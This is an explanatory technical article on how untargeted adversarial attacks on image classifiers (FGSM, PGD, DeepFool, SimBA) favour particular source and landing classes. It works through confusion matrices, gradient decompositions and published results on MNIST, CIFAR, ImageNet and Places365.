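# Class-targeted and asymmetric adversarial attacks on image classifiers

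## What an uneven attack is and how to measure it

An adversarial attack on an image classifier is a small, deliberate change to an image that makes the classifier give the wrong label. The change is often too faint for a person to notice. Many attacks count as successful if the classifier gives any wrong label, and researchers usually summarize such an attack by the share of test images on which it succeeds. That share doesn't show whether the attack succeeds on nearly every image of one class and few of another, or whether most of its successes produce the same few wrong labels. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) warned that an average over all classes can give a false sense of robustness, which is particularly dangerous if an important class, such as humans, is the vulnerable one.

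### The classifier, the attacker and the size limit

An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image and returns one score, a *logit*, for each class it knows. Its label for the image is the class with the highest logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1,\dots,z_C$ into positive numbers that add up to one, so that they can serve as probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{C} e^{z_j}}$$

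Cross-entropy loss is $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the classifier assigns to the true class $y$. The loss is near 0 when $p_y$ is near 1, and large when $p_y$ is near 0. Training lowers this loss, and many attacks raise it. The *margin* is the true class's logit minus the highest logit among the other classes. It is positive when the classifier labels the image correctly and negative when it does not.

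Suppose a photograph of a cat gets the logits 4 for cat, 3 for dog and −1 for truck. The softmax probabilities are then about 0.73, 0.27 and 0.005, the loss is 0.32 and the margin is 1. To turn the label into "dog", an attack has to close a gap of one between two logits. To turn it into "truck", it has to close a gap of five. (Usage varies in older work: Wei, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning*, give the name "logits" to the softmax probabilities.)

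*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) advises anyone testing a defence to write down a threat model, meaning the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities. An *untargeted* attack aims for any wrong label, while a *targeted* attack must produce one label fixed in advance. A white-box attacker knows the whole network and can compute how each pixel affects the loss, whereas a black-box attacker can at most submit images and see the outputs. Most work on uneven attacks assumes a white-box attacker.

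The attacker's capability is usually defined by a limit on the size of the change, or perturbation. An L-infinity limit caps the change to any single pixel value. A common choice for small colour photographs is 8/255, which lets each red, green or blue value move by at most 8 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255, about 3% of the range. An L2 limit caps the Euclidean length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. This lets an attack change a few pixels a lot if it leaves the rest alone. A 32-by-32 colour image has 3,072 values, and moving all of them by the full 8/255 gives an L2 length of about 1.74.

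With the limit $\epsilon$ in place, Carlini and colleagues give a common definition of robustness as the worst-case loss, where $f$ is the classifier, $L$ the loss and $\mathcal{D}$ the measure of distance between images:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x':\,\mathcal{D}(x,x')\le\epsilon} L\big(f(x'),y\big)\right]$$

The maximum selects the most harmful allowed change to one image. The expectation then averages over all images regardless of class, which hides differences between classes. Measuring an uneven attack mostly means taking the same average separately for each true class and recording which wrong label the classifier predicted.

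### What "asymmetric" and "class-targeted" can mean

The *source class* is the true class of the image under attack, and the *landing class* is the wrong class the classifier assigns after the attack, whether or not the attacker chose it. Writers use "asymmetric" for at least three different patterns in how source and landing classes relate.

*Source imbalance* means that attack success differs between source classes. Wei and colleagues attacked a classifier of handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) with FGSM, a one-step gradient attack, and fooled it on 99.5% of the 1s but only 77.1% of the 2s.

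*Landing imbalance* means that successful attacks are concentrated in a few landing classes. *Almost for Free* (2026) describes an attack that passes images through a small optimised filter, and reports an example on ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes. In one setting, the class "window screen" received 39.1% of the successful attacks, whereas an even spread would give each class 0.1%.

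*Pair asymmetry* means that an attack makes the classifier mistake class A for class B more often than B for A. In the digit experiment, the attack made the classifier read 52.4% of the 1s as 8s, but only 3.3% of the 8s as 1s. The direction can matter a great deal in practice. Carlini and colleagues point out that the makers of a malware detector may care only about malicious programs that pass as benign.

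These are worth distinguishing because each can occur without the others, and a remedy for one may not help with another. *Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2022), for example, treats source imbalance and landing imbalance as separate problems and gives each its own term in the training objective. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) uses "asymmetric" in a largely unrelated sense, for an attack that must be sparing with its queries because some of the classifier's answers are worse for the attacker than others, for instance because they trigger a review.

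"Class-targeted" is ambiguous too. It can describe an attacker's aim of making the classifier output a chosen label. These attacks can also be uneven, because some labels are harder to reach than others. Against a ResNet (a widely used type of network) on the 100-class CIFAR-100 dataset, the targeted attack in *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) succeeded 95.3% of the time when the chosen label was "bicycle" and 14.6% when it was "road". The term can also describe an attack's unintended tendency to push images toward particular classes. *Improving Adversarial Robustness with Self-Paced Hard-Class Pair Reweighting* (Hou, Han and Li, 2022) found that an untargeted attack on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, made the classifier label over 40% of cat images as dogs, and concluded that "untargeted adversaries are actually targeted". What follows is mainly about this unintended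 tendency.

### An attack confusion matrix, worked through

The basic record of an uneven attack is a table with one row for each source class and one column for each label the classifier gives after the attack. *Clustering Effect of (Linearized) Adversarial Robust Models* (Bai, Yan and colleagues, 2021) calls this table the *attack confusion matrix* and defines the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ as the rate at which the attack turns class $i$ into class $j$. The paper shows the matrix for both untargeted and targeted attacks. In an untargeted matrix, each image is counted in only one cell, so a cat classified as "dog" cannot also count toward "truck". For a targeted matrix, the attack is run separately for each target class, so all the rates in a row can be high.

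Here is an invented untargeted example with 100 images per class, all of which the classifier labelled correctly before the attack.

| Source class | Labelled cat | Labelled dog | Labelled truck | Fooling rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 10 | 80 | 10 | 90% |
| Dog | 35 | 60 | 5 | 40% |
| Truck | 10 | 10 | 80 | 20% |
| Errors landing in the column | 45 | 90 | 15 | 50% overall |

The *fooling rate* is the share of images whose predicted label the attack changes. Overall, it is 150 out of 300, or 50%. An attack that fooled the classifier on half the images in each class, and split those errors equally between the two wrong labels, would have the same overall rate, so you can't tell the two attacks apart by this rate alone.

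The fooling rates by source class do distinguish them: 90%, 40% and 20%. The *worst-class fooling rate* reduces these to one figure, which is the truck's 20% for someone who wants the attack to work on every class and the cat's 90% for someone defending the classifier. *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training* (Tian, Kuang and colleagues, 2021) uses two other summaries, both based on each class's accuracy under attack. They are the gap between the best and worst class, here 80% minus 10%, or 70 points, and the variance of the class accuracies, here about 867 squared points. Both are zero for the even attack.

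The bottom row shows the landing imbalance. Of the 150 errors, 60% land in dog, 30% in cat and 10% in truck, so the share in the top $k$ landing classes is 60% for $k=1$ and 90% for $k=2$. The choice of $k$ can change how two attacks compare. *Almost for Free* lists the five most common landing classes for a strong and a faint version of its attack. With $k=5$, the shares of successes are similar, at about 39% for the strong version and 43% for the faint one, but with $k=1$ they are 20.1% and 39.1%.

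Entropy avoids the choice of $k$. If $q_k$ is the share of errors that land in class $k$, the entropy of the landing distribution is

$$H = -\sum_{k} q_k \log_2 q_k$$

Shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 give an entropy of 1.30 bits. An even spread over three classes gives $\log_2 3 = 1.58$ bits, and a single landing class gives zero. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of landing classes, here about 2.5 out of 3. Some papers report a different entropy under a similar name. Wei and colleagues, for example, compute theirs from the softmax probabilities of each attacked image, so it measures how uncertain the prediction is for that image rather than how the errors spread over classes.

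An overall entropy can also miss a strong pattern. For example, an attack might turn every fooled cat into a dog, every fooled dog into a truck and every fooled truck into a cat, at equal rates. The landing distribution would be perfectly even, although the source class determines the result. Computing the entropy of each row as well would reveal this pattern.

Pair asymmetry is the difference between two mirrored cells, such as cat-to-dog and dog-to-cat. The attack turns cats into dogs 80% of the time and dogs into cats 35% of the time, a difference of 45 points. The difference is 5 points between truck and dog and zero between cat and truck. Most of the 45 points comes from source imbalance, meaning that cats are easier to fool than dogs, rather than from confusion that runs only from cat to dog. Among fooled images, the preference is nearly equal in both directions, since 80 of the 90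 fooled cats (89%) were classified as dogs and 35 of the 40 fooled dogs (88%) were classified as cats.

Source imbalance similarly affects the landing shares. An image cannot land in its own class, so a class whose images are seldom fooled can receive a larger share of the errors. If the 90 fooled cats, 40 fooled dogs and 20 fooled trucks had been split evenly between the other two labels, cat would have received 20% of the errors, dog 37% and truck 43%. Those figures are a fairer baseline for the observed 30%, 60% and 10% than a third each. This correction can matter with three or ten classes but makes little difference with 1,000.

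The same arithmetic can be applied to the digit matrix that Wei and colleagues published. The average fooling rate over the ten digits is 90%, but the column sums show that the digits 8, 5 and 2 together receive 73% of the errors. The landing entropy is 2.7 bits out of a possible 3.3. Here the pair asymmetry between 1 and 8 remains after the check for source imbalance, since 53% of the fooled 1s became 8s and only 4% of the fooled 8s became 1s.

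It is less clear how common such one-way pairs are. Tian and colleagues drew matrices for six image datasets and found all of them roughly symmetric, with high cells in matching positions across the diagonal. Their classifiers had undergone adversarial training (training on attacked images), whereas the digit classifier had no defence. A colour-coded chart can also look roughly symmetric when the two rates in a pair differ considerably.

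A matrix describes one attack at one strength. In a repeated version of FGSM on the same digits, Wei and colleagues fooled 32.5% of the 1s and 2.6% of the 2s after one step. After five steps, the rates were 99.7% and 92.4%. The 2s were still harder to fool, but the gap shrank from 30 points to 7 because a rate cannot rise above 100%. One way to avoid this limit is to measure the average number of steps an attack needs for each source class, which Sun and colleagues use alongside the diagonal of the matrix.

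### Class frequencies and ordinary errors

The invented matrix had equal numbers of cats, dogs and trucks. Suppose the test set held 100 cats, 100 dogs and 800 trucks instead, and the attack worked as before on each class. It would now fool 90 cats, 40 dogs and 160 trucks, so the overall fooling rate would drop from 50% to 29%. Trucks, the hardest class to attack, would make up more than half of the fooled images, and the share of errors landing in cat would rise from 30% to 40%. These changes come entirely from the new mix of classes. Rates within each row don't depend on that mix, and landing shares become comparable between datasets once every source class has equal weight.

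A classifier can also fail completely on a rare class with little effect on its average accuracy. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), a study of sound classifiers, states that failing on every example of a class lowers overall accuracy by at most that class's share of the data. Trucks made up about 3% of its data, so an attack that succeeded on 96% of them lowered overall accuracy by less than 3 percentage points.

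Class frequencies in the training data also matter because they shape the classifier. *Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity* (2022) compared ordinary and adversarially trained classifiers on data with unequal class sizes. Adversarial training widened the accuracy gap between classes. On synthetic data and MNIST, it widened the gap more as class sizes grew more unequal, but this did not happen on CIFAR. *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Hyperspectral Image* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) studied aerial images with hundreds of colour bands, where attacks caused images from many classes to be misclassified as a single class. To remedy this, it proposes a training loss with one term that divides each class's loss by the number of examples in the class and by one minus the share of recent errors that landed in that class.

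It also helps to compare the matrix with the mistakes the classifier makes without any attack. Tian and colleagues give both tables for an adversarially trained classifier tested on 1,000 images of cats. Before the attack, it labelled 710 correctly and called 88 dogs. Under attack, it labelled 262 correctly and called 254 dogs. The attack caused many more errors, but the share of errors labelled "dog" rose only from 30% to 34%. Without the earlier figures, the 254 "dog" labels could suggest that the attack pushes cats strongly towards that class.

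Clean errors also affect what counts as a success. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, count success only on images that the classifier had right to begin with, which gives a simple identity:

$$\text{accuracy under attack} = \text{clean accuracy} \times (1 - \text{success rate})$$

For the cats above, the classifier is wrong on 73.8% of the images under attack, but the success rate by this definition is about 63%, assuming that the images it already misclassified stayed misclassified. The gap comes from those earlier errors, and it varies from class to class. Including them makes a class that was already hard to classify look easier to attack than it is.

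Other authors count any change of prediction as a success, even if the first prediction was wrong. The choice makes little difference for an accurate classifier, but it can matter for a less accurate one. *On the Reversibility of Adversarial Attacks* (Li, Sánchez-Matilla and colleagues, 2022) therefore distinguishes the true class from the originally predicted class. The paper's digit classifier was right on 97.35% of its training images, so the two classes were usually the same. Its best scene classifier, which had 365 classes, was right only 54.25% of the time. For that classifier, a matrix with true classes in its rows would describe something quite different from one with originally predicted classes in its rows.

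The simplest way to exclude ordinary errors is to drop every image that the classifier gets wrong, but this can leave some classes with more images than others. Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, kept only the images that all seven of their networks labelled correctly. That left 19,025 images. Each kind of bird had about 33 on average, but each breed of dog had only 19, because the networks often confuse breeds.

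## How FGSM, PGD and DeepFool arrive at a wrong class

An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, so its tendency to produce some wrong classes more than others comes from how it calculates the pixel changes. *Resisting Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks using Diverse Decision Boundaries* (Alam, Datta and colleagues, 2022) divides attacks by the problem they try to solve. A maximum-loss attack, such as FGSM or PGD, raises the classifier's loss as far as it can within a fixed limit on the size of the change. PGD does this by repeating FGSM in small steps. A minimum-norm attack, such as DeepFool, looks for the smallest change that alters the label.

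All three attacks use gradients. The gradient of a quantity, written $\nabla$, lists how fast the quantity changes as each pixel value changes. Moving an image along $\nabla z_k$ raises the logit of class $k$ faster than moving it the same Euclidean distance in any other direction. A white-box attacker can compute gradients by backpropagation, which works backwards through the network from its output and is also used in training.

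### How wrong classes enter the loss gradient

FGSM and PGD usually try to raise the cross-entropy loss. With the softmax written out, the loss for an image of true class $y$ is

$$L = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

The derivative of the last term is an average of all the logit gradients, weighted by the softmax probabilities:

$$\nabla L = -\nabla z_y + \sum_j p_j \nabla z_j$$

Because the probabilities add up to one, $\nabla z_y$ equals $\sum_j p_j \nabla z_y$. Putting this into the formula and dropping the term for $j=y$, which is zero, leaves a sum over the wrong classes:

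$$\nabla L = \sum_{j \neq y} p_j \left(\nabla z_j - \nabla z_y\right)$$

Each bracket is the direction in which class $j$ gains fastest on the true class, and its weight is the probability the classifier gives to class $j$. Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023) derive the same sum for targeted attacks in *Logit Margin Matters*, where the target replaces the true class and the attacker lowers the loss instead of raising it. They note that a class loses its influence on the gradient as its probability approaches zero.

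The weights fall quickly as the logit decreases because the ratio of two softmax probabilities is $e^{z_a - z_b}$. A class whose logit is one higher than another's gets 2.7 times the weight, and a class whose logit is five higher gets 148 times the weight. For the photograph with logits of 4 for cat, 3 for dog and −1 for truck, dog has 98% of the total weight on wrong classes.

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, regroup the sum in a way that makes the role of the runner-up, the wrong class with the highest logit, easier to see. If the classes are numbered by logit, with the true class first, then

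$$\nabla L = (1-p_1)\nabla(z_2 - z_1) + (1-p_1-p_2)\nabla(z_3 - z_2) + \dots$$

The coefficients get smaller further down the ranking, so the gap between the true class and the runner-up always has the largest coefficient. In the cat photograph, the coefficient is 0.27 for that gap and 0.005 for the gap between dog and truck.

The image does not always end up in the runner-up class. A class's contribution to the gradient is its probability times the length of its bracket, and some logits respond to pixel changes much more strongly than others. When there are many classes, the runner-up may also have only a small share of the weight. On ImageNet, it might have a probability of 2% while the other 998 wrong classes share 8%, which gives it a fifth of the weight. Every bracket also contains $-\nabla z_y$, so part of the gradient lowers the true class's logit. That part narrows the gap for every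 wrong class equally, which favors the class with the smallest gap.

The total weight on wrong classes is $1-p_y$, which is tiny when the classifier is confident. This makes the gradient small but doesn't change its direction, and attacks usually rescale it. However, if the gradient is too small, rounding error distorts it. Yu and colleagues study this problem because it can make a classifier look more robust than it is.

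### FGSM

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. The attacker runs the image through the classifier once, computes the loss for the true class and backpropagates to find the gradient at every pixel value. The attack then discards the size of each entry and keeps only its sign. It raises a pixel value by $\epsilon$ where the sign is positive and lowers it by $\epsilon$ where the sign is negative:

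$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla L)$$

The attack uses the sign because, if the loss were a linear function of the pixels, the best use of an L-infinity limit would be to move every pixel value by the full amount. These small changes can add up to a shift of $\epsilon m n$ in a linear score with $n$ inputs whose weights have an average size of $m$. With 3,072 pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, an average weight of 0.01 and a limit of 8/255, the shift is about 0.96, nearly enough to close the gap between the cat and dog scores in the photograph above.

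For a linear classifier with two classes, FGSM finds the most damaging change exactly. Goodfellow and colleagues showed this with a classifier that separated handwritten 3s from 7s, whose error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at $\epsilon = 0.25$. In that case, only one wrong label is possible. Goodfellow and colleagues note that with more classes, a single perturbation usually cannot line up with the weights of every class. The sign at each pixel then depends on the weighted sum of all the bracketed terms, so the classes that contribute most to the gradient determine most of the signs.

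Taking the sign of the gradient can also change which classes the attack favours. *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (Ozbulak, Gasparyan and colleagues, 2020) explains that this discards the relative sizes of the gradient's entries, so every pixel moves by the same amount. A class whose score rises a little with each of many pixels can therefore gain more from FGSM than from a step along the gradient itself, which changes the most sensitive pixels most.

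The argument from linearity holds only close to the original image. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* proposed that networks are vulnerable because they behave too linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this linearity assumption by finding the regions of input space where a network is exactly linear. Original images and their FGSM versions lay in different regions, and the network was less linear in the FGSM direction than in random ones. Since the logit gradients can change along the way, a full-sized step may land in a different class from the one that contributed most at the start.

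### DeepFool

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, start from distance instead of loss. Suppose that the classifier is linear. The boundary between the true class and class $k$ is the set of points where their logits are equal, and the distance to it is the present gap divided by the rate at which the gap closes. DeepFool heads for the class with the smallest ratio:

$$\hat{k} = \arg\min_{k \neq y} \frac{z_y - z_k}{\lVert \nabla z_k - \nabla z_y \rVert_2}$$

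A neural network is not linear, so DeepFool repeats the calculation:

1. Compute every logit and its gradient at the current image.
2. For each wrong class, divide the logit gap by the length of the gradient difference.
3. Choose the class with the smallest ratio and move straight towards its estimated boundary, by exactly that distance.
4. Stop if the label has changed. Otherwise return to the first step.

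The altered image can end up exactly on the boundary, so DeepFool finally enlarges the whole change by 2% to push the image across. An L-infinity version divides the gap between the class scores by the sum of the absolute values of the gradient difference instead of its Euclidean length, and moves every pixel that affects the gap by the same amount.

DeepFool does not use softmax probabilities to choose a class. It can choose a class with a probability of one in a thousand if that class's logit responds strongly enough to small pixel changes. Likely classes still have an advantage because their logits are closer to the original class's logit. DeepFool may also choose a different class at each pass, and it stops when the label changes to any other class, so an image can end up in a class other than the one it first moved towards. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues describe the method as greedy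 and do not guarantee that it finds the smallest possible change.

In the DeepFool paper's experiments, DeepFool usually needed fewer than three iterations. Its average change was about a fifth the size of FGSM's on a small MNIST network and a twenty-fifth on GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network. Part of this difference arises because FGSM used one $\epsilon$ for all images, large enough to fool the network on 90% of them, while DeepFool adjusted the size of the change for each image. The two attacks can still produce the same wrong label. In the paper's opening illustration, both made the network classify a whale as a "turtle".

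Software settings can also limit which wrong class DeepFool reaches. The version described in *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri et al., 2018) lets the user set how many classes to test. If the user tests only the classes with the ten highest logits on ImageNet, the attack cannot move toward any other class, however close its boundary is.

### A linear example

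An example with two wrong classes and two pixel values shows how the rules differ. Suppose the true class's logit is 2 higher than that of class $a$ and 3 higher than that of class $b$, so $a$ has the second-highest logit. The gradient differences are $(1,0)$ for $a$ and $(0,3)$ for $b$, so raising the first pixel value by 1 narrows the gap to $a$ by 1, and raising the second by 1 narrows the gap to $b$ by 3.

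| | Class a | Class b |
|---|---|---|
| Logit gap | 2 | 3 |
| Gradient difference | (1, 0) | (0, 3) |
| Softmax probability | 0.114 | 0.042 |
| Contribution to the loss gradient | (0.114, 0) | (0, 0.126) |
| Distance to the boundary (DeepFool's ratio) | 2 | 1 |
| Distance along the normalised gradient | 2.98 | 1.35 |
| FGSM's $\epsilon$ at the boundary | 2 | 1 |

DeepFool compares 2/1 with 3/3 and chooses $b$. Its step is $(0,1)$, with an L2 length of 1.

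The loss gradient is $(0.114, 0.126)$. Class $a$ has 2.7 times the weight of $b$, but $b$'s logit difference is three times as steep, so $b$ contributes slightly more to the gradient. Dividing the gradient by its length gives the direction $(0.67, 0.74)$. A step in that direction reaches $b$ at a distance of about 1.35, which is 35% farther than DeepFool moves, because much of the step changes the first pixel, which doesn't bring the image closer to $b$.

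FGSM replaces the gradient with its signs, $(1,1)$, and reaches $b$ at $\epsilon = 1$. This is the smallest possible L-infinity change, although the L2 length of the step is 1.41. An attacker can find these crossing points by trying different step sizes. *Foolbox* (Rauber, Brendel and Bethge, 2017) describes a library whose versions of FGSM and the plain gradient step search for the smallest step that fools the classifier. The library also includes L-BFGS, an optimisation attack that needs a target class. If the user doesn't name one, the library uses the wrong class that the plain gradient step reached.

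All three methods agree here, but a small change to the example makes DeepFool and FGSM disagree. Suppose the gaps are still 2 and 3, but both classes depend on a single pixel value, with gradient differences of $+1$ for $a$ and $-2.5$ for $b$. Lowering the pixel value by 1.2 now reaches the boundary with $b$, while raising it by 2 reaches the boundary with $a$. DeepFool chooses $b$ because its boundary is closer. The loss gradient is barely positive, at $0.114 - 0.105 = 0.009$, so FGSM raises the pixel value and moves toward $a$. With a limit of 1.5, FGSM fails, although lowering the pixel value by the same amount would have produced a wrong label.

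### What repeated steps change

*Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) extended FGSM into the basic iterative method. This method takes a small sign step, clips the result so that no pixel value differs from the original by more than $\epsilon$, computes a new gradient and repeats. In the paper's experiments, each step changed a pixel value by 1 on a scale of 0 to 255, and the attack used 10 steps when $\epsilon$ was 8.

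Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is the same procedure in the more general form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used. The attacker:

1. Picks a random starting point within the size limit.
2. Computes the loss gradient there.
3. Takes a step of size $\alpha$ in the direction of its signs.
4. Moves the result back to the nearest allowed image if it has gone past the limit.
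5. Repeats from the second step a fixed number of times, and may then begin again from another random start.

In symbols, with $\Pi$ for the fourth operation, each step is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla L(x^t))\right)$$

*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) writes the PGD step with the gradient instead of its signs, and notes that the projection has a simple exact formula for both L2 and L-infinity limits.

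An iterative attack recomputes the weights $p_j$ at every step. If one step brings the image closer to class $b$, then $p_b$ rises and $b$ counts for more in the next gradient, so a class that gains early can keep gaining. This happens in the two-pixel example when the attacker takes normalised gradient steps of length 0.25.

| Steps taken | Gap to a | Gap to b | Weight of b relative to a |
|---|---|---|---|
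| 0 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 1.83 | 2.44 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 1.70 | 1.81 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 1.61 | 1.10 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 1.57 | 0.37 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 1.54 | −0.38 | 6.8 |

By the third step, $b$ has overtaken $a$ as the runner-up, and the attack moves almost entirely along the second pixel. It crosses into $b$ at a distance of about 1.10 from the original image, compared with 1.35 for the single step. Class $a$ started with a higher probability than $b$, but $b$ gained faster because its logit was more sensitive. With sign steps, recomputing the weights would make no difference in this example, because both entries of the gradient stay positive throughout.

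The preference usually persists after the label has changed. PGD keeps raising the loss until its steps run out, and once some wrong class $r$ has nearly all the probability, the sum reduces to $\nabla z_r - \nabla z_y$. *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* proves the equivalent result for targeted attacks. When one class other than the target has a probability of at least 0.9, the gradient is approximately the difference between the logit gradients of the target and that class.

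Reinforcement can also keep an attack from finding a wrong class that is within the limit. In the one-pixel example, PGD without a random start raises the pixel value at the first step. This increases $p_a$ and reduces $p_b$, so every later step goes the same way and the attack never finds $b$. A random start within the limit of 1.5 leads to $b$ about 49% of the time, and two starts succeed about 74% of the time. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (2019) gives a similar example for an attack that lowers the margin, where two random starts have a 75% chance of finding the only wrong class within the limit.

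It is hard to tell from the usual statistics how often this happens in real networks. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several images. The end points were far apart, but their losses were very similar. Because the loss depends only on $p_y$, two end points with the same loss can have different labels, so this result doesn't show whether the starting point affects which class the attack reaches. To find out, researchers would need to track the label and the wrong-class probabilities during the attack. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) records the image after every PGD step to track losses, gradients and predictions, and contrasts this with the standard practice of examining only the final image.

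### Drift between classes in black-box attacks

Some black-box attacks that lower the same probability, $p_y$, appear to settle on a wrong class much less readily. In *Opportunistic Target Selection*, Tariolle and Yger (2026) studied attackers who can see the classifier's output probabilities but not its gradients. SimBA, for example, tries one small pattern at a time and keeps it if the true class's probability falls. It does this regardless of which wrong class gains, so one accepted change may favour a dog and the next a truck. Tariolle and Yger call this *class drift* and argue that it wastes queries.

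Their remedy is to run the untargeted attack briefly, then fix the target as whichever wrong class scores highest. They tested it on five ImageNet classifiers with SimBA, Square Attack (which tries random square patches) and Bandits (which estimates the gradient from its queries). Each attack ran on 100 images per classifier in three modes: untargeted, with the early switch, and with an "oracle" target, the class that an untargeted run with the same random seed had eventually reached. That made 4,500 runs, all with an L-infinity limit of 8/255. SimBA and Square Attack had up to 10,000 iterations per image and Bandits 5,000.

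The table gives success rates for the untargeted, switched and oracle modes, in that order.

| Attack | ResNet-50 | All five classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| SimBA | 43%, 70%, 70% | 67%, 75%, 76% |
| Square Attack with cross-entropy | 81%, 94%, 95% | 96%, 99%, 99% |
| Bandits | 25%, 24%, 25% | 37%, 34%, 35% |

Tariolle and Yger found the gains for Square Attack in a version they had deliberately weakened. By default, the attack lowers the margin between the true class and the current runner-up, which always steers it toward that runner-up. They replaced the margin with cross-entropy to test the attack without this guidance. In a separate test on ResNet-50 with 15,000 iterations, the cross-entropy version succeeded on 85.0% of images, or 98.0% when it switched early to a fixed target. The default version reached 98.7% with or without the switch. Fixing a target therefore seems to have much the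 same effect as lowering the margin.

The choice of target strongly affects the success rate. When Tariolle and Yger picked a wrong class at random, success on ResNet-50 fell to 14% for SimBA and 53% for Square Attack, well below the untargeted rates. Targeting the runner-up on the original image worked almost as well as the early switch. SimBA succeeded 79% of the time with the runner-up and 80% with the early switch, while Square Attack reached 96% with either. The original image was therefore usually enough to identify a good target. This agrees with the gradient formula, in which the runner-up starts with the largest weight.

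The evidence for drift is less direct. On ResNet-50, the class that led early in SimBA's runs was always the runner-up on the original image. But across the five classifiers, the leading class at the switch matched the untargeted run's final class only 35% to 75% of the time for SimBA and Square Attack, so the other runs must have moved toward a different class. Tariolle and Yger also compared perturbations with those of an attack aimed at the oracle class, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Untargeted SimBA scored 0.17 and switched SimBA 0.87. Some of this difference is built into the comparison, since a switched attack and an oracle attack will take similar paths whenever they have the same target.

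Tariolle and Yger think Bandits did not improve because its gradient estimates already give it a consistent direction. If so, its early leader should usually have matched the final class, but it did in only 5% to 21% of cases, the lowest rate of the three. Bandits also failed on most images, and its estimates are noisier than a true gradient, so the result is weak evidence about PGD, which the study did not test. The idea that PGD tends to stay with an early leader is based on the formula and on examples such as the one above.

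The early switch also made no significant difference on two adversarially trained classifiers, where the attack tended either to succeed within 100 iterations or to fail altogether. All the tests used ImageNet, and Tariolle and Yger expect less drift with fewer classes for the probability to spread over.

### From one image to a dataset

The gradient decomposition is exact for any differentiable classifier with a softmax output. It shows that, at a particular image, the wrong classes with the most influence on the loss gradient are those that are already likely or whose logits respond strongly to the pixels. DeepFool's ratio favours classes in a similar way, based on distance. Kurakin and colleagues noticed that a typical untargeted attack on ImageNet may only replace one breed of sled dog with another. They found such mistakes uninteresting and proposed targeting the least likely class instead,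 which could make the classifier label a dog as an aeroplane.

An attack that moves every image to its original runner-up class can still spread its errors evenly across a dataset. In a ten-class test set, this happens if the runners-up for each source class are divided equally among the other nine classes. If "dog" is the runner-up for half of the fooled images, the same rule puts half of the errors in "dog". An uneven spread therefore requires something more, such as a class that is the runner-up for many kinds of images, or one whose logit is unusually sensitive on most images. Only counts of the classes where attacked images land, taken over many images, can show whether trained networks have such classes.

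The formulas also do not determine whether changing one class into another is easier than the reverse. In a linear classifier, the gradient difference between two classes has the same length in both directions, so DeepFool's distances from cat to dog and from dog to cat can differ only because the logit gaps differ. In a deep network, the gradients also vary from image to image. A typical cat image may be much closer to the boundary between the two classes than a typical dog image, or the reverse.

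## Where untargeted attacks land

Li and colleagues (2022) used DeepFool and an untargeted version of FGSM to attack three classifiers trained on Places365, a dataset of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. They then checked how highly each classifier had ranked the resulting wrong class for the original image. The table gives the share of results at each rank.

| Attack | Classifier | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 2nd to 5th |
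|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | AlexNet | 29.90% | 13.82% | 8.54% | 5.98% | 58.24% |
| FGSM | ResNet-18 | 37.85% | 16.68% | 9.35% | 6.50% | 70.38% |
| FGSM | ResNet-50 | 41.10% | 17.02% | 9.61% | 6.14% | 73.87% |
| DeepFool | AlexNet | 73.40% | 13.83% | 4.68% | 2.77% | 97.14% |
| DeepFool | ResNet-18 | 67.11% | 17.11% | 5.26% | 5.26% | 94.74% |
| DeepFool | ResNet-50 | 65.79% | 18.42% | 5.26% | 2.63% | 92.10% |

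At least 58.24% of the FGSM results and 92.10% of the DeepFool results were in the second to fifth most likely classes, compared with 1.1% if the new class were picked at random. DeepFool also reached the second most likely class much more often than FGSM did, at 65.79% against 41.10% on ResNet-50.

This difference fits the way the two attacks work. DeepFool stops just past the first boundary it crosses, which is often the runner-up's because that class has the smallest logit gap. FGSM takes one fixed-size step in a direction that depends on all the likely wrong classes, so it can miss the runner-up's region or pass through it. FGSM reached the runner-up least often on AlexNet, the least accurate of the three networks. A less accurate network may spread its probability over more wrong classes, which would give the runner-up less weight in the gradient, but Li and colleagues did not test this.

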